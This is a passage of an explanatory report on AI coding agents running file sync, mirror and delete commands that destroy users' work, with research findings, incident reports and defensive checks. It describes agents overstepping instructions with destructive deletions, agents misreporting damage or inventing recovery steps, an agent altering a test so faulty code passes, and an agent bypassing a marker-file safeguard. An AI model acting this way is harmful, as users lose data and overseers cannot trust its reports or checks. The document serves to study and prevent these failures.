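An agent that has listed both folders still has to use what it found. There is some evidence that models often fail to do so and that a more deliberate procedure helps.

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Ok, 2026) presents BLACKSWAN, a method in which an agent tries to prove itself wrong before it changes anything. The agent predicts what an action should achieve and thinks of specific ways it could go wrong. It then checks for these problems using what it has already seen, or by taking further actions that only read information. It goes ahead only if none of these problems turns out to be real.

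Applied to a sync, the method might work like this. The agent plans to mirror the team's bucket to a local folder with `--delete` and expects to bring in colleagues' changes without losing anything. It suspects that the local folder may hold files that the bucket lacks, so it lists both. It finds a week of results that exist only in the local folder and drops the `--delete` option.

Oh and Ok tested BLACKSWAN on difficult tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Compared with the best alternative method, BLACKSWAN raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points when the model used its thinking mode and by 25.2 points when it didn't. They conclude that agents have an underused ability to recognize their own mistakes. But the success rate counts completed tasks, so we can't tell from it how many destructive actions the method prevented. An agent also won't check whether the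 source is incomplete if that possibility never occurs to it.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines cases in which a model has the relevant information and still acts badly. The researchers had models move through simple text-based grid worlds. They estimated each model's beliefs about its surroundings from its reports and its internal activity, then compared those beliefs with the actions it preferred. Some failures seemed to arise from how the model turned information into action rather than from missing information. The researchers caution that their measurements don't identify the cause of each individual failure.

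A grid world is very different from a folder of research data, so the finding may not carry over. If it does, telling an agent to list both folders before every sync won't be enough, because the agent might describe the contents accurately and then run the command it had already planned.

### Which steps researchers have measured

| Step | Closest evidence | Does it involve syncing? |
|---|---|---|
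| Know the deletion rule | Tests of predicting a command's effects | Not established |
| Identify the authoritative side | AutoElicit, which doesn't separate this from the later steps | Yes, in a small number of requests |
| Look at both sides | Gains from checking before acting in simulated apps | No |
| Let the answer change the command | Tests of preserving a user's edits, and the grid worlds | None mentioned |

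Researchers have not measured any of the four steps separately for sync commands. They could do so without new technology by preparing pairs of cases with the same request and the same two folder names, changing only which folder holds the recent work. An agent that always treats the local folder as the source would be right in one case of each pair. It would score 50 percent if each case counted separately, and zero if it had to get both cases in a pair right. An agent that picked a direction at random would get both right in a quarter of the pairs.

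The experimenter could check the agent's record to see whether it listed both folders before running the command. The experimenter could also have the agent say beforehand which folder is authoritative and which files the command will delete. An agent that named the laptop but then put the backup first in the command would have made a slip, the type of error that AutoElicit excludes, while one that named the backup would have misjudged what the user wanted. A third version of each case, with an empty source, would test whether the agent stops when the direction is right but the files are missing.

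## Reports of agents that misjudged which copy mattered

Users have described hundreds of cases in which an agent damaged their files. To show that an agent got a sync wrong, a report would have to include the command, what the source and destination held beforehand, and what disappeared. Web searches up to October 2026 found no confirmed case of an agent losing data with `rsync --delete`, `aws s3 sync --delete` or `robocopy /MIR` (the mirroring option of a copying program built into Windows).

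This is weak evidence that there are none. The searches rarely reached issue pages on GitHub, where developers report many faults in agents, and they did not cover agents that used gsutil or rclone.

Reports of people making this mistake are easier to find than reports of agents making it, and they often include the command. lm2 (2025), a user of rclone's forum, ran `rclone sync -P remote:/ ./local` from the wrong folder, so rclone changed a different folder from the one lm2 intended. Its log listed dozens or even hundreds of deleted files that were not in the source. The closest reports about agents either involve a different command or don't include the command.

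### Old files copied over newer ones

The closest match to a reversed sync involves a single file. In *Overwriting Remote Work Without Confirmation*, a thread on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, a user describes having the same Python program on a PC and a Raspberry Pi. The agent had been editing the Pi's copy directly, so that copy was newer. Then the session crashed, and the restarted agent had no memory of the earlier work.

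The user asked the agent to fix a sound problem on the Pi. It was supposed to download the Pi's copy, change it and upload it again. According to the user, it skipped the download and uploaded the old file from the PC with `scp`, a program that copies files between computers. The Pi had no version control, and the user had not yet backed up the new code, so it was lost.

The agent treated the PC's copy as authoritative and never looked at the Pi's. The user had also told it earlier to work only on the Pi. It is unclear which instructions the agent still had after the restart, but under all of them the Pi's copy was the one to keep.

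A Cursor representative suggested a standing rule that the agent compare the two files' dates before any upload. That might not have helped here. It is unclear from the thread whether the agent made its fix in the PC's outdated copy before uploading it. If it did, that copy had the later date, and rsync's `--update` option would not have stopped the upload either.

The representative also asked for the ID of the chat session to find out why the model had skipped the download. The user didn't post it, so the only account of the incident is the user's. The representative established that automatic approval was on, which explains why nobody saw the command before it ran. The user had turned it on for a different project.

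A post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, describes a larger loss of the same kind. The user says Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, replaced local code with old code from the project's repository. The user had no backup, and a search of Git's records, the editor's history and the disk recovered nothing useful. The post doesn't show what Codex ran, but if the account is right, the agent treated the repository as the current version when the recent work existed only on the user's computer.

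### Requests to sync, back up or remove a duplicate

*Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* describes an incident in May 2026 on a Windows server that ran live websites. The user's entire prompt was "sync". While syncing a Git repository, the agent hit a permission problem and tried to delete a folder with `rd /s /q`, which removes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The quotation marks around the path were wrong. According to the user, Windows therefore read the path as `C:\`, the top of the main drive, and the command deleted about 250 gigabytes.

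Despite the prompt, this loss came from a mistake in carrying out the task, not from sync direction. The user claims to have recovered the exact command from Cursor's logs but posted only its general form.

Three days earlier, another Cursor user had asked for a backup of one project to OneDrive every 15 minutes. In *Critical Data Mismanagement and Accidental 100GB Migration by AI Agent*, the user reports that the agent instead moved or synced the whole `D:` drive, more than 100 gigabytes. Afterward, the drive held only placeholders, small stand-ins for files stored in the cloud.

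A Cursor representative thought the files were almost certainly recoverable from OneDrive and advised blocking several commands, including `robocopy /MIR`. The advice was general, and the thread doesn't show whether the agent had used robocopy. If the agent moved the files, it made the same error as the agents in AutoElicit that moved files when the user wanted a copy.

*Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning* describes a script that worked much like a mirror. It was meant to fill a folder with starter files, and it deleted its output folder before copying them. Deleting everything in D and then copying S leaves only S, as a mirror does. By default, the output folder was the one where the user kept daily notes and projects. The agent ran the script without explaining this, and the user's notes were deleted.

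The agent then restored the folder from the user's online repository. The restoration looked successful, but the repository held only the original outline because the user had deliberately kept personal files out of it. This time, there was nothing left in the destination to compare with the partial source.

In *Agent deleting files*, a user had two copies of an app's folder, one of them a backup. The user had the agent check that the main copy contained the latest files, then approved a command to delete the duplicate, but it deleted both. This resembles the AutoElicit requests about duplicates, except that the user had said which copy to delete.

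The harness, the program that runs the agent, can also be at fault. In *Remote-SSH physically deletes recently-edited tracked files when a second client connects*, a Cursor user reported losing the most recently edited files. The user guessed from the logs that the editor had compared them with an outdated or empty snapshot and deleted whatever the snapshot lacked. That would be an empty-source failure in the harness, not a bad decision by the model.

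### The 290 reports

Individual threads describe incidents in detail but don't show what is typical. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from a US government database of security flaws. The collection excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

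The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits that demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They went through 100 reports by hand to define categories of causes and effects, and an agent then labelled all 290. They compared the agent's labels with their own for the first 100, reviewed the rest by hand and refined the definitions as they went.

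The figures on harm come from the 207 incidents and exploits. Each figure excludes reports that didn't give the relevant detail, so the number of reports counted varies.

| What happened | Share | Base, within the 207 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted something | 39% | Reports in which the type of damage is known |
| The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong | 68% | Reports in which the agent's reaction is known |
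| Some or all of the loss was unrecoverable | 40% | Reports in which it is known whether the user could recover |

Overwriting and other harmful writes were slightly more common than deletion, at 44 percent to 39 percent, and leaked secrets made up the remaining 17 percent. A reversed sync both deletes and overwrites files. Multiplying 39 by 40 percent would not give the share of permanent deletions, because the two figures have different bases and deletions may be harder to undo than other damage.

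As for the agents' reactions, 21 percent recognized the harm and apologized, and 11 percent gave false accounts, such as made-up recovery steps.

Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes in all 290 reports. The model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and the user's review to 105, with many reports counted more than once. In 130 reports, the model's action didn't match what the user wanted. It pursued the wrong goal in 76 of these, went beyond the task in 50 and used a tool incorrectly in 27. So misunderstandings outnumber slips in this collection, although "wrong goal" also covers cases such as changing a test so that faulty code passes.

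#### No sync command in the list

The paper describes each of the 290 reports in one line, and none of these descriptions names rsync, `aws s3 sync`, gsutil, rclone or robocopy. Some of the full reports might still involve one of them, because a one-line description can leave out the command.

But several of the descriptions concern copies, and the agent's mistake would have been just as harmful in a sync. The table's second column is inferred from the description.

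| What the agent did | Assumption that would explain it |
|---|---|
| Copied empty iCloud placeholders, then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents | The copy was complete |
| Reset a working folder to match the online version, destroying two days of work | The online version was current |
| Deleted a folder that the user wanted removed only if it was empty | The files in it were duplicates |
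| Deleted a backup of a project's history during a cleanup | The backup was clutter |
| Followed folder links while removing working copies of a project, deleting the user's Windows profile folders | Everything inside the copies belonged to them |

The second row is the closest to a sync in the wrong direction. The agent ran `git reset --hard origin/main`, which makes the files that Git tracks match Git's record of the online version. In effect, the command treated the online version as the source and the working folder as the destination, although the newest work was in the working folder. The command contains no word like "delete" or "sync", so a search for sync commands misses it.

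The source in the iCloud case was partial, which a list of file names may not reveal. If the placeholders had the same names as the real files, mirroring them to a good backup would have deleted nothing. But because the sizes differed, the mirror would have replaced the full documents with empty ones.

### Why the collection gives no failure rate

As with AutoElicit's counts, calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many syncs went well. People rarely post about those, so ten reported losses could come from a thousand syncs or ten million. The count of failures is incomplete too, since many people who lose files never report it publicly.

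The same problem affects comparisons between products. The collection has 97 reports about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 28 about GitHub Copilot. The difference could mean that Claude Code damages files more often, that more people give it access to their files, or that its users are more likely to file public bug reports.

The 68 percent figure overstates how often agents overlook damage. If an agent notices that it has deleted the wrong folder and restores it at once, the user may have nothing to complain about, so the case is less likely to enter the collection.

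Bad syncs are probably also underreported because a reversed sync, like the one in the laptop example, is much harder to spot than a whole drive disappearing. The user may find out weeks later and not connect the loss with an agent.

The lack of sync commands also doesn't show that agents handle them safely. Even if none of the 158 confirmed incidents involved a sync, and they were a random sample of all such incidents, which they aren't, syncs could still cause nearly one incident in fifty. If syncs caused a share p of incidents, the chance of a sample without any would be (1 − p)¹⁵⁸, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1.9 percent.

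### 48,218 files behind folder links

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the post, but two TechRadar articles, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and *'I broke something'*, preserve the main details.

The project was software for analyzing historical stock-options data. The developer asked the agent for a series of repairs and told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", which in this project meant a test copy of the files.

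This mirror was an incomplete copy containing 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere. These junctions led back to the live project, so a program that opened one and deleted the files inside would delete the originals.

The project's own script, `build_mirror.py`, could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a cleanup script to clear out the old mirror. The cleanup script had a safeguard for linked folders, but according to TechRadar, it protected only the folders at the level of the junctions, not those nested below them. The cleanup script followed the links and removed 55,550 files in all.

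The two articles disagree about the 7,332 files that make up the difference between 55,550 and 48,218. In one, they are files that the agent successfully copied from the old mirror. In the other, which rounds the number to 7,300, they are files that it was supposed to delete anyway. The second explanation makes more sense, because the old mirror's own files were disposable and would not count as a loss:

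55,550 deleted − 7,332 disposable = 48,218 live files

The deletion also reached the folder where Git stores a project's history. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. The developer had no up-to-date copy on GitHub or a similar service.

The agent correctly treated the live files as authoritative, since its instructions were to protect them, but it mistook pointers to the originals in the other folder for disposable copies. No sync tool was at fault, but an agent could make the same mistake before a sync if it concluded from a folder's name, such as `mirror` or `backup`, that everything inside was a spare.

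Unlike most of the agents in the 290 reports, this one noticed what it had done. It told the developer, "stop and read this. I broke something", and described the damage.

The evidence is thin because both articles rely on one person's deleted post. TechRadar quotes an archived copy and uses "allegedly" in its headline. But the mechanism is plausible. The folder-link case in the table above, which was public by March 2026, also involved Claude Code and Windows junctions.

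### A missing record in Terraform

An agent can also be misled when something other than a folder is empty. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, described such a case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. He used Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers, databases and other cloud resources. It records what it manages in a state file.

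In February 2026, Grigorev started work on a new computer but left Terraform's state file on the old one. When Claude Code ran Terraform, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create them again. The course platform was still running normally, but the missing record made it look absent, much as an unmounted disk makes files look deleted.

That mistake only produced duplicates, and the loss came about an hour later. While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev brought over an archive with the old state file. The agent unpacked it over the new one and ran `terraform destroy`, which removes whatever the state file lists. With the new state file, the command should have removed only the remaining duplicates, but the old one listed the live platform, so the command removed that, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

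Grigorev's own decisions played a considerable part. He added a new project to the existing setup, although the agent had advised him to keep it separate. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he doesn't blame the agent. He says he was running it without permission checks, told it about the archive before making sure the cleanup had finished, and agreed when it proposed `terraform destroy`.

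The agent replaced the state file and then ran a command whose effect depended on it, apparently without checking what the file now listed. Grigorev hadn't noticed that the file had changed. He had told the agent earlier to leave the live platform alone, delete only the new resources and show him the list first.

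## Checks that catch the mistake, and what can be recovered

Grigorev had asked to see a list before the agent deleted anything. A dry run produces such a list for a mirroring command. There are several other ways to stop a bad run, but few work both when the source and destination are swapped and when the source is empty.

The table shows how seven checks apply to two of the earlier cases. In the first, the user swaps the source and destination, so the command makes the laptop match last week's backup and destroys work in 90 of the laptop's 1,000 files, deleting 50 and overwriting 40. In the second, the direction is right but the laptop's folder is empty, so the command would delete all 970 files from the backup.

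| Check | Swapped command | Empty source |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 100 deletions | Doesn't stop it | Stops it, but rsync deletes 100 files first |
| Counting the files on both sides | 970 against 1,000 looks normal | 0 against 970 is obviously wrong |
| Comparing the files' dates | The newest files are in the destination | The source has no files to compare |
| Marker file in the source | Stops it if only the laptop has the marker | Stops it |
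| Requiring a mounted disk | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if the cause is an unmounted disk |
| Read-only access to the laptop's files | Stops it | Doesn't stop it |
| Dry run | Lists 50 deletions and 40 updates | Lists 970 deletions |

### Deletion limits

rsync and rclone both have an option called `--max-delete`. According to the rsync manual, rsync deletes files until it reaches the limit, then skips all further deletions. At the end, it prints a warning with the number it skipped and normally exits with code 25. It doesn't count the deletions in advance. With a limit of 100 and an empty source, rsync deletes 100 of the backup's files and keeps the other 870. (Folders count towards the limit too, but this example has none.)

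The limit applies to each run separately, which is dangerous for a scheduled job. If nobody reacts to the warning, the next run deletes another 100 files. After nine runs, 70 files are left. The tenth run deletes those without exceeding the limit, so it exits with code 0, which indicates success. A job that runs every three hours would empty the backup 27 hours after the first bad run.

The same limit wouldn't stop the swapped command, which deletes only 50 files. A limit of 30 would allow the correct command, which deletes 20 files, but the swapped one would still delete 30 of the user's new files before the limit stopped further deletions. That command would also overwrite the 40 edited files, because the limit doesn't apply to overwriting.

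Since version 3.0.0, `--max-delete=0` has made rsync warn about extra files without deleting any. Older versions, including the 2.6.9 that Simon's Mac was running in 2023, treat 0 as "unlimited". The manual suggests `--max-delete=-1` for anyone who doesn't know which version they have.

rclone's limit is off by default. rclone's reference page describes it as a limit on the number of deletions but doesn't explain whether rclone checks the total before it starts. It is safer to assume that rclone can delete up to 100 files before a limit of 100 stops it. A user can find out by mirroring an empty folder onto a scratch folder of three files with `--max-delete 1`. rclone also has `--max-delete-size`, which limits the total size of the deleted files. That could protect a few large videos but would do little for 50 short documents.

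A script can avoid the partial deletion by counting first. This command does a dry run and prints the number of files and folders that rsync would delete:

`rsync -ani --delete laptop/ backup/ | grep -c '^\*deleting'`

If the number is too high, the script stops before rsync deletes anything. This also works with Amazon's and Google's tools, which have no built-in deletion limit but can do a dry run.

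### Listing both sides first

Counting the files on each side takes seconds and exposes an empty source. It may also expose a partial one: when the laptop's second disk is absent, the laptop has 800 files and the backup has 970, which should make the user look further. But a count may not expose the swapped command, which has 970 files in its source and 1,000 in its destination, because a week of ordinary work could produce the same difference.

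The dates are more useful. In the swapped case, the newest 90 files are all in the destination, because the user created or edited them after the last backup. If the newest work is on the side the command will change, the user or agent should find out why before running it.

A mirroring command that looks like a mistake may be intentional, since the two folders look much the same when a user is restoring damaged files from a backup. An agent therefore has to consider both the folders and the user's request, and ask the user if the request doesn't make the intention clear.

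### Marker files and mount checks

A marker file is a small file with an agreed name that the user puts in the source. A script looks for it and runs the mirror only if it is there:

`test -e "$1/.marker" && rsync -a --delete --exclude=/.marker "$1/" "$2/"`

`$1` and `$2` are the first and second folders the user gives the script. If the first is empty, or is a mount point whose disk is missing, it has no marker and rsync never starts.

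The marker can also catch a swapped command, but only if the backup doesn't have one. The command excludes the marker because an ordinary mirror would copy it to the backup, and the script would then accept either folder as the source. The script must also look for the marker in whichever folder comes first in the command. If it always looks in the laptop's folder, it will find the marker even when the laptop is the destination.

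The marker only works if the user creates it while the disk is mounted. If the disk is unmounted, the marker goes into the empty folder on the main disk, and mounting the disk then hides it. As a result, the script won't run while the disk is present but will run when it is missing.

A single marker doesn't protect against a partial source. In the laptop example, the main folder would still have its marker if the second disk were missing, so the second disk needs its own. For a website, the build program can delete the old marker when it starts and write a new one as its last step. A build that fails halfway then leaves no marker, and the live site stays up. In cloud storage, the marker can be an object under the right prefix, so a mistyped prefix fails the check.

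On Linux, a script can also check directly that a disk is mounted:

`mountpoint -q /mnt/DATA && rsync -a --delete /mnt/DATA/ /backup/`

This would have prevented the kind of loss Janto asked about. It doesn't detect a disk that is mounted but empty, or one whose files someone has deleted. It also doesn't detect a swapped source and destination, since both disks are normally mounted when someone makes that mistake.

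All these checks can fail if an agent treats them as obstacles. An agent trying to fix a failing backup script could create the missing marker itself, so the error message should explain what the marker is for.

### Read-only access

A correct mirror only reads from its source, so if the account that runs the command can't write to the authoritative copy, the correct command still works and the reversed one fails. Someone who downloads from a team's bucket can use credentials that allow listing and reading but not writing or deleting. The laptop backup could run under a separate account that can read the user's files but not change them.

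The restriction has to cover the folders, because on Linux and macOS a program needs write permission on a folder to delete a file inside it, and the file's own permissions normally don't matter. Marking the files as read-only wouldn't stop a reversed mirror from deleting them. It wouldn't stop rsync from overwriting them either, because by default rsync writes a new copy of a file and moves it into the old one's place.

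Like a marker file that only the laptop has, read-only access to the source stops a swapped command even if nobody notices the mistake. But it is hard to use with an agent that both edits a project and backs it up, because the agent needs to write to the project. The harness would have to run the backup under a different account. Read-only access also doesn't protect against an empty source, since the job must be able to write to the backup.

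### Reading a dry run

The rsync manual strongly recommends a dry run before using `--delete`. But rsync is silent by default, so a dry run can print nothing even if the real command would delete hundreds of files. The user has to add `-v` or `-i` to see a list. An agent that runs `rsync -a -n --delete backup/ laptop/` and gets no output could easily conclude there is nothing to do.

With `-i`, rsync prints a line for each change. Suppose the backup is on another machine and the user runs the command on her laptop. The table shows three of the lines she would see in each direction.

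| File | Laptop to backup (right) | Backup to laptop (reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| New results, only on the laptop | `<f+++++++++ results.csv` | `*deleting results.csv` |
| Chapter edited this week | `<f.st...... chapter.txt` | `>f.st...... chapter.txt` |
| Old draft, only in the backup | `*deleting draft.txt` | `>f+++++++++ draft.txt` |

`<` means that rsync is sending a file to the other machine, and `>` means that it is receiving one. The `f` stands for "file", and the plus signs mean that the file is new to the destination. `s` means that the sizes differ, and `t` means that the modification times differ.

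The arrows show the direction only if one side is remote. If both folders are on the same computer, rsync prints `>` in either direction, so the user has to recognize the file names. For example, a deletion line for `results.csv` is a clear warning to someone who knows that the file holds this week's results.

The line for the edited chapter is less helpful. It gives no sign of whether the new version is replacing the old one or the reverse, and apart from the arrow it is the same in both directions. There is a way to find out. The `--update` option makes rsync skip files that are newer at the destination, so the user can do one dry run without it and one with it:

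Newer files that the command would overwrite = updates without `--update` − updates with `--update`

This is 40 − 40 = 0 for the correct command and 40 − 0 = 40 for the reversed one. The result is only as reliable as the files' dates, but a script can use it to check for overwriting, which is easy to miss.

rclone can write a similar report with `--combined`. It marks files that only the destination has with `-`, files that only the source has with `+`, and files that differ with `*`. Swapping the two locations turns every `+` into a `-` and leaves the `*` lines as they were. Amazon's tool is easier to read because its dry run, `--dryrun`, labels each line as an upload, a download or a deletion and gives the full location.

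#### Long listings

In the laptop example, the list has 110 lines in either direction. The correct command gives 50 new files, 40 updates and 20 deletions, and the reversed one gives 20 new files, 40 updates and 50 deletions. Someone who skims the list will see much the same mixture both times.

Deletions are harder to spot in the output of larger jobs. If a run copies 10,000 files and deletes 50, only about one line in 200 is a deletion. rsync normally deletes files in each folder just before it updates that folder, so the deletions are scattered through the list. They may not appear on the last screen of text, or in the part an agent reads if the output is cut short.

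Listing the deletions separately is better. rclone's `--missing-on-src` option writes the names of files that exist only at the destination, which are the files an unfiltered run would delete. In rsync, adding `--existing` and `--ignore-existing` to a dry run leaves out the copies and updates. The list then has 50 names instead of 110, but it omits the 40 files that the command would overwrite.

A dry run is accurate only at the moment it runs. If a disk fails at midnight, a dry run from the previous afternoon doesn't protect the backup that starts at 1 a.m. Scheduled jobs need checks immediately before each mirror run.

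### Approval rules that read only the command

A harness that asks for approval usually bases its decision on the command's text, but a correct backup command and a reversed one contain the same words, so a rule that blocks `--delete` stops both and a rule that allows `rsync` lets both through. The user could catch the swap by allowing only the exact text of the correct command. But when the laptop's folder is empty, the harmful command is identical to the harmless one, so no rule about the text can distinguish them.

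Zhong and colleagues compared the built-in filters of six harnesses in 2026. Claude Code had about 150 rules, GitHub Copilot in the editor VS Code had 122, Codex had 120, Google's Gemini CLI had 75, the open-source OpenCode had 10 and Cursor had none. They don't break the rules down by command, so the comparison doesn't show which harnesses would stop at `rsync --delete` or `aws s3 sync --delete`. The rules may also have changed since.

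In Codex, a user's own rules could cause trouble because they match the beginning of a command. In one example, Codex asked to run a script that edited a single file and offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, which would cover any edit made with that program. If a user approved a correct backup and accepted a similar rule for `rsync -a --delete`, the reversed command would later run without a prompt.

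Sandboxes, which limit the files a command can reach, can make a reversed mirroring command harder to catch. Suppose a sandbox lets commands read the whole disk but write only inside the project folder, and the backup is outside that folder. The correct command has to write to the backup, so the sandbox blocks it and the harness asks the user for approval. The reversed command only reads the backup and writes to the project, so it runs without asking and deletes her work.

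Prompts don't always help when they do appear. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of their 290 reports, and that the prompt gave the user too little information in 31. For a mirroring command, a better prompt would include the results of a dry run, such as "deletes 50 files from `laptop/` and overwrites 40 newer ones". A harness could approve the dry runs automatically, but it would have to account for each tool's options, since `-n` doesn't give a dry run in `gcloud storage rsync`.

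#### CARE

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate filter that examines each command just before it runs. The filter is given the command and some information about the paths, such as where the project folder is and where links lead, but not the user's request, the conversation or the agent's reasoning.

CARE first undoes tricks that disguise a command, such as splitting `rm` into separate letters. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

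Risk = 0.3 × type of command + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × known patterns + 0.1 × structure

It allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. In between, it blocks the command if some of the evidence is strong, and otherwise asks a language model to decide.

One of the paper's examples is an rsync command:

`rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`

CARE scored the rsync command 0.40 for its type, because rsync can transfer files over a network, and 0.75 for matching a pattern for transfers between machines. The other two scores were zero, so the total was 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just under the threshold for blocking. The language model rated the command safe, and it ran. Without the `--delete` option, the command could overwrite files on the other machine but not remove files that were missing from the source.

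The published scores suggest that CARE would allow a mirror between two ordinary folders in the project without asking the language model. The type score would again be 0.40, the path score would be zero, and the pattern for transfers between machines presumably wouldn't match, so the total would be 0.12. Swapping the folders wouldn't change the total, because CARE uses the highest path score regardless of order. This is a calculation and not a test, and one of CARE's 139 pattern rules might cover `--delete`.

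Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands. It blocked 167 of the 220 dangerous ones (75.9 percent) and 3 of the 329 safe ones (0.9 percent), taking 2.3 milliseconds on average. Without the language model, it blocked the same share of dangerous commands but 6 safe ones instead of 3. The model's only effect in this test was to allow three harmless rsync commands between machines that CARE would otherwise have blocked.

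The language model made CARE less effective against 600 commands that the same model, acting as an agent, had written when asked for attacks. Without any filter, 74.8 percent of them ran successfully in a sandbox. CARE's fixed rules alone cut this to 37.3 percent, but adding the language model raised it to 52.5 percent because the model approved some commands that the rules had flagged.

CARE is useful against commands that are dangerous almost anywhere, such as one that erases a system folder. Its test set labels each command as dangerous or safe, but no single label fits every use of a mirroring command. Liu and colleagues describe CARE as partial protection that should be used alongside sandboxes and other defenses.

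### Holding changes until the user approves them

Another approach is to let the command run but keep its changes provisional. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between an agent and the real files. When the agent deletes or overwrites a file, YoloFS records the change and shows the agent the folder as if the change had happened, but leaves the original alone. After each command, the agent sees a summary of what changed and can go back to an earlier state, but it can't commit changes to the real files. At the end, the user reviews the changes and either commits or discards them.

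The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks. In each task, a routine command secretly did damage. For example, a program that was supposed to check code for errors deleted source files, and a formatting tool deleted documentation. In some tasks the agent could have found the problem by reading a script, and in others it was hidden in a compiled program.

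Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it examined the program first and asked the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In the remaining 3, it saw the changes but treated them as part of the job. The originals were still safe because the user could reject the changes before committing them.

None of the 11 tasks was a sync. The closest was a deployment script that copied a project's source folder elsewhere and then deleted the original. Claude Code noticed the deletion but considered it normal for a deployment, so this was one of the 3 cases where it didn't undo the change. A reversed mirror could well end the same way, because an agent that has added `--delete` expects to see deletions. The 8 successes involved changes that made no sense for the task, such as a code checker deleting code, and the projects had only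 10 to 41 lines of code.

The user would have a better chance of catching a reversed mirror, because her review would show 50 files deleted, 40 modified and 20 created on the laptop. A dry run gives the same information, and carries the same risk that she skims a long list, but forgetting to do one would no longer cause her to lose the files.

YoloFS also lets the user set rules for particular folders. A "read-only" rule on the laptop's folder would block the reversed mirror, whatever command the agent used. YoloFS's permission prompts show the path and whether the agent is trying to read or write, so they could reveal the direction. If a backup is outside the project, the correct command would trigger a prompt for permission to write to it, while the reversed one would trigger a prompt for permission to read from it.

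YoloFS covers only local files, and Zhong and colleagues treat cloud services as a separate problem. If an agent runs `aws s3 sync ./data s3://team-data --delete`, the command immediately deletes any objects in the bucket that are missing from `./data`, and discarding the session doesn't bring them back. If the agent syncs from the bucket to the local folder instead, YoloFS holds the changes, so they can still be discarded.

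### Recovering the files

After a bad run, the first step is to stop any scheduled jobs, because the next mirror can carry the loss to another backup. What the user can recover depends mostly on what she set up beforehand. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew the outcome, users could recover easily in 31 percent and with considerable effort in 29 percent.

#### Backup folders

rsync's `--backup-dir` option moves files into a separate folder instead of deleting or overwriting them:

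`rsync -a --delete --backup-dir=../removed-monday laptop/ backup/`

rsync interprets a relative path like this one from the destination, so the folder appears next to `backup/`. If the user swaps the two locations, it appears next to `laptop/` and contains the 50 new files and the old contents of the 40 edited ones, which here means this week's work. Copying all 90 back gives her 1,020 files, the original 1,000 plus the 20 that she had discarded. With an empty source, the folder would contain all 970 files from the backup.

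The folder that holds the saved files should be outside the destination, because the source doesn't have it and the next mirror could delete it. The folder also needs a new name for each run, or a later run may replace a saved file with another of the same name. The saved files take up space, so the user has to clear out old ones.

rclone has a `--backup-dir` option for the same purpose. Both tools use it only if it is in the command, so it is best to put it in the script or shortcut that people and agents normally use.

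#### Cloud storage

Amazon S3 keeps old versions of objects only if the bucket's owner has turned on versioning. A deletion then adds a marker that hides the object, and an overwrite adds a new version while keeping the old one. If mirroring an empty source deletes 970 objects, the owner can restore them by removing the 970 markers. Many owners set a rule that permanently erases old versions after a certain time.

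Google Cloud Storage's soft delete feature keeps deleted and overwritten objects for seven days by default. The owner can choose a longer period or turn the feature off. A week is enough time to recover a website that suddenly disappears, but it may be too short for a loss that someone finds by chance, like that of the OneDrive user who ignored missing files for two weeks.

Both features protect only the bucket. When a reversed command downloads an old backup onto a laptop, the bucket loses nothing because it is the source, but it never had the user's new work. Versioning might give her an older copy of a chapter, but not the version she wrote this week.

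#### An ordinary disk

Without any of these, the user has to hope that the data is still on the disk. Deleting a file normally marks its space as free but leaves the contents until something else uses that space, so recovery software can sometimes find them. The user should stop using the disk at once and install the software on a different one. Recovery is more likely to work on a traditional hard disk than on a solid-state drive, which often erases freed space automatically soon after a deletion.

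The 40 overwritten files may be as recoverable as the 50 deleted ones. Rsync normally writes a new copy and moves it into place, so the replaced file's contents stay in freed space, like those of a deleted file. With the `--inplace` option, rsync writes directly over the existing data. Even without that option, the reversed run writes 60 files to the laptop (40 old versions and 20 discarded files), and some of them may overwrite data in the space it has just freed.

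Copies may also exist outside the two folders, in sent emails, a code editor's history, Git or the operating system's snapshots. For files the user created after her last backup, these may be the only copies left.
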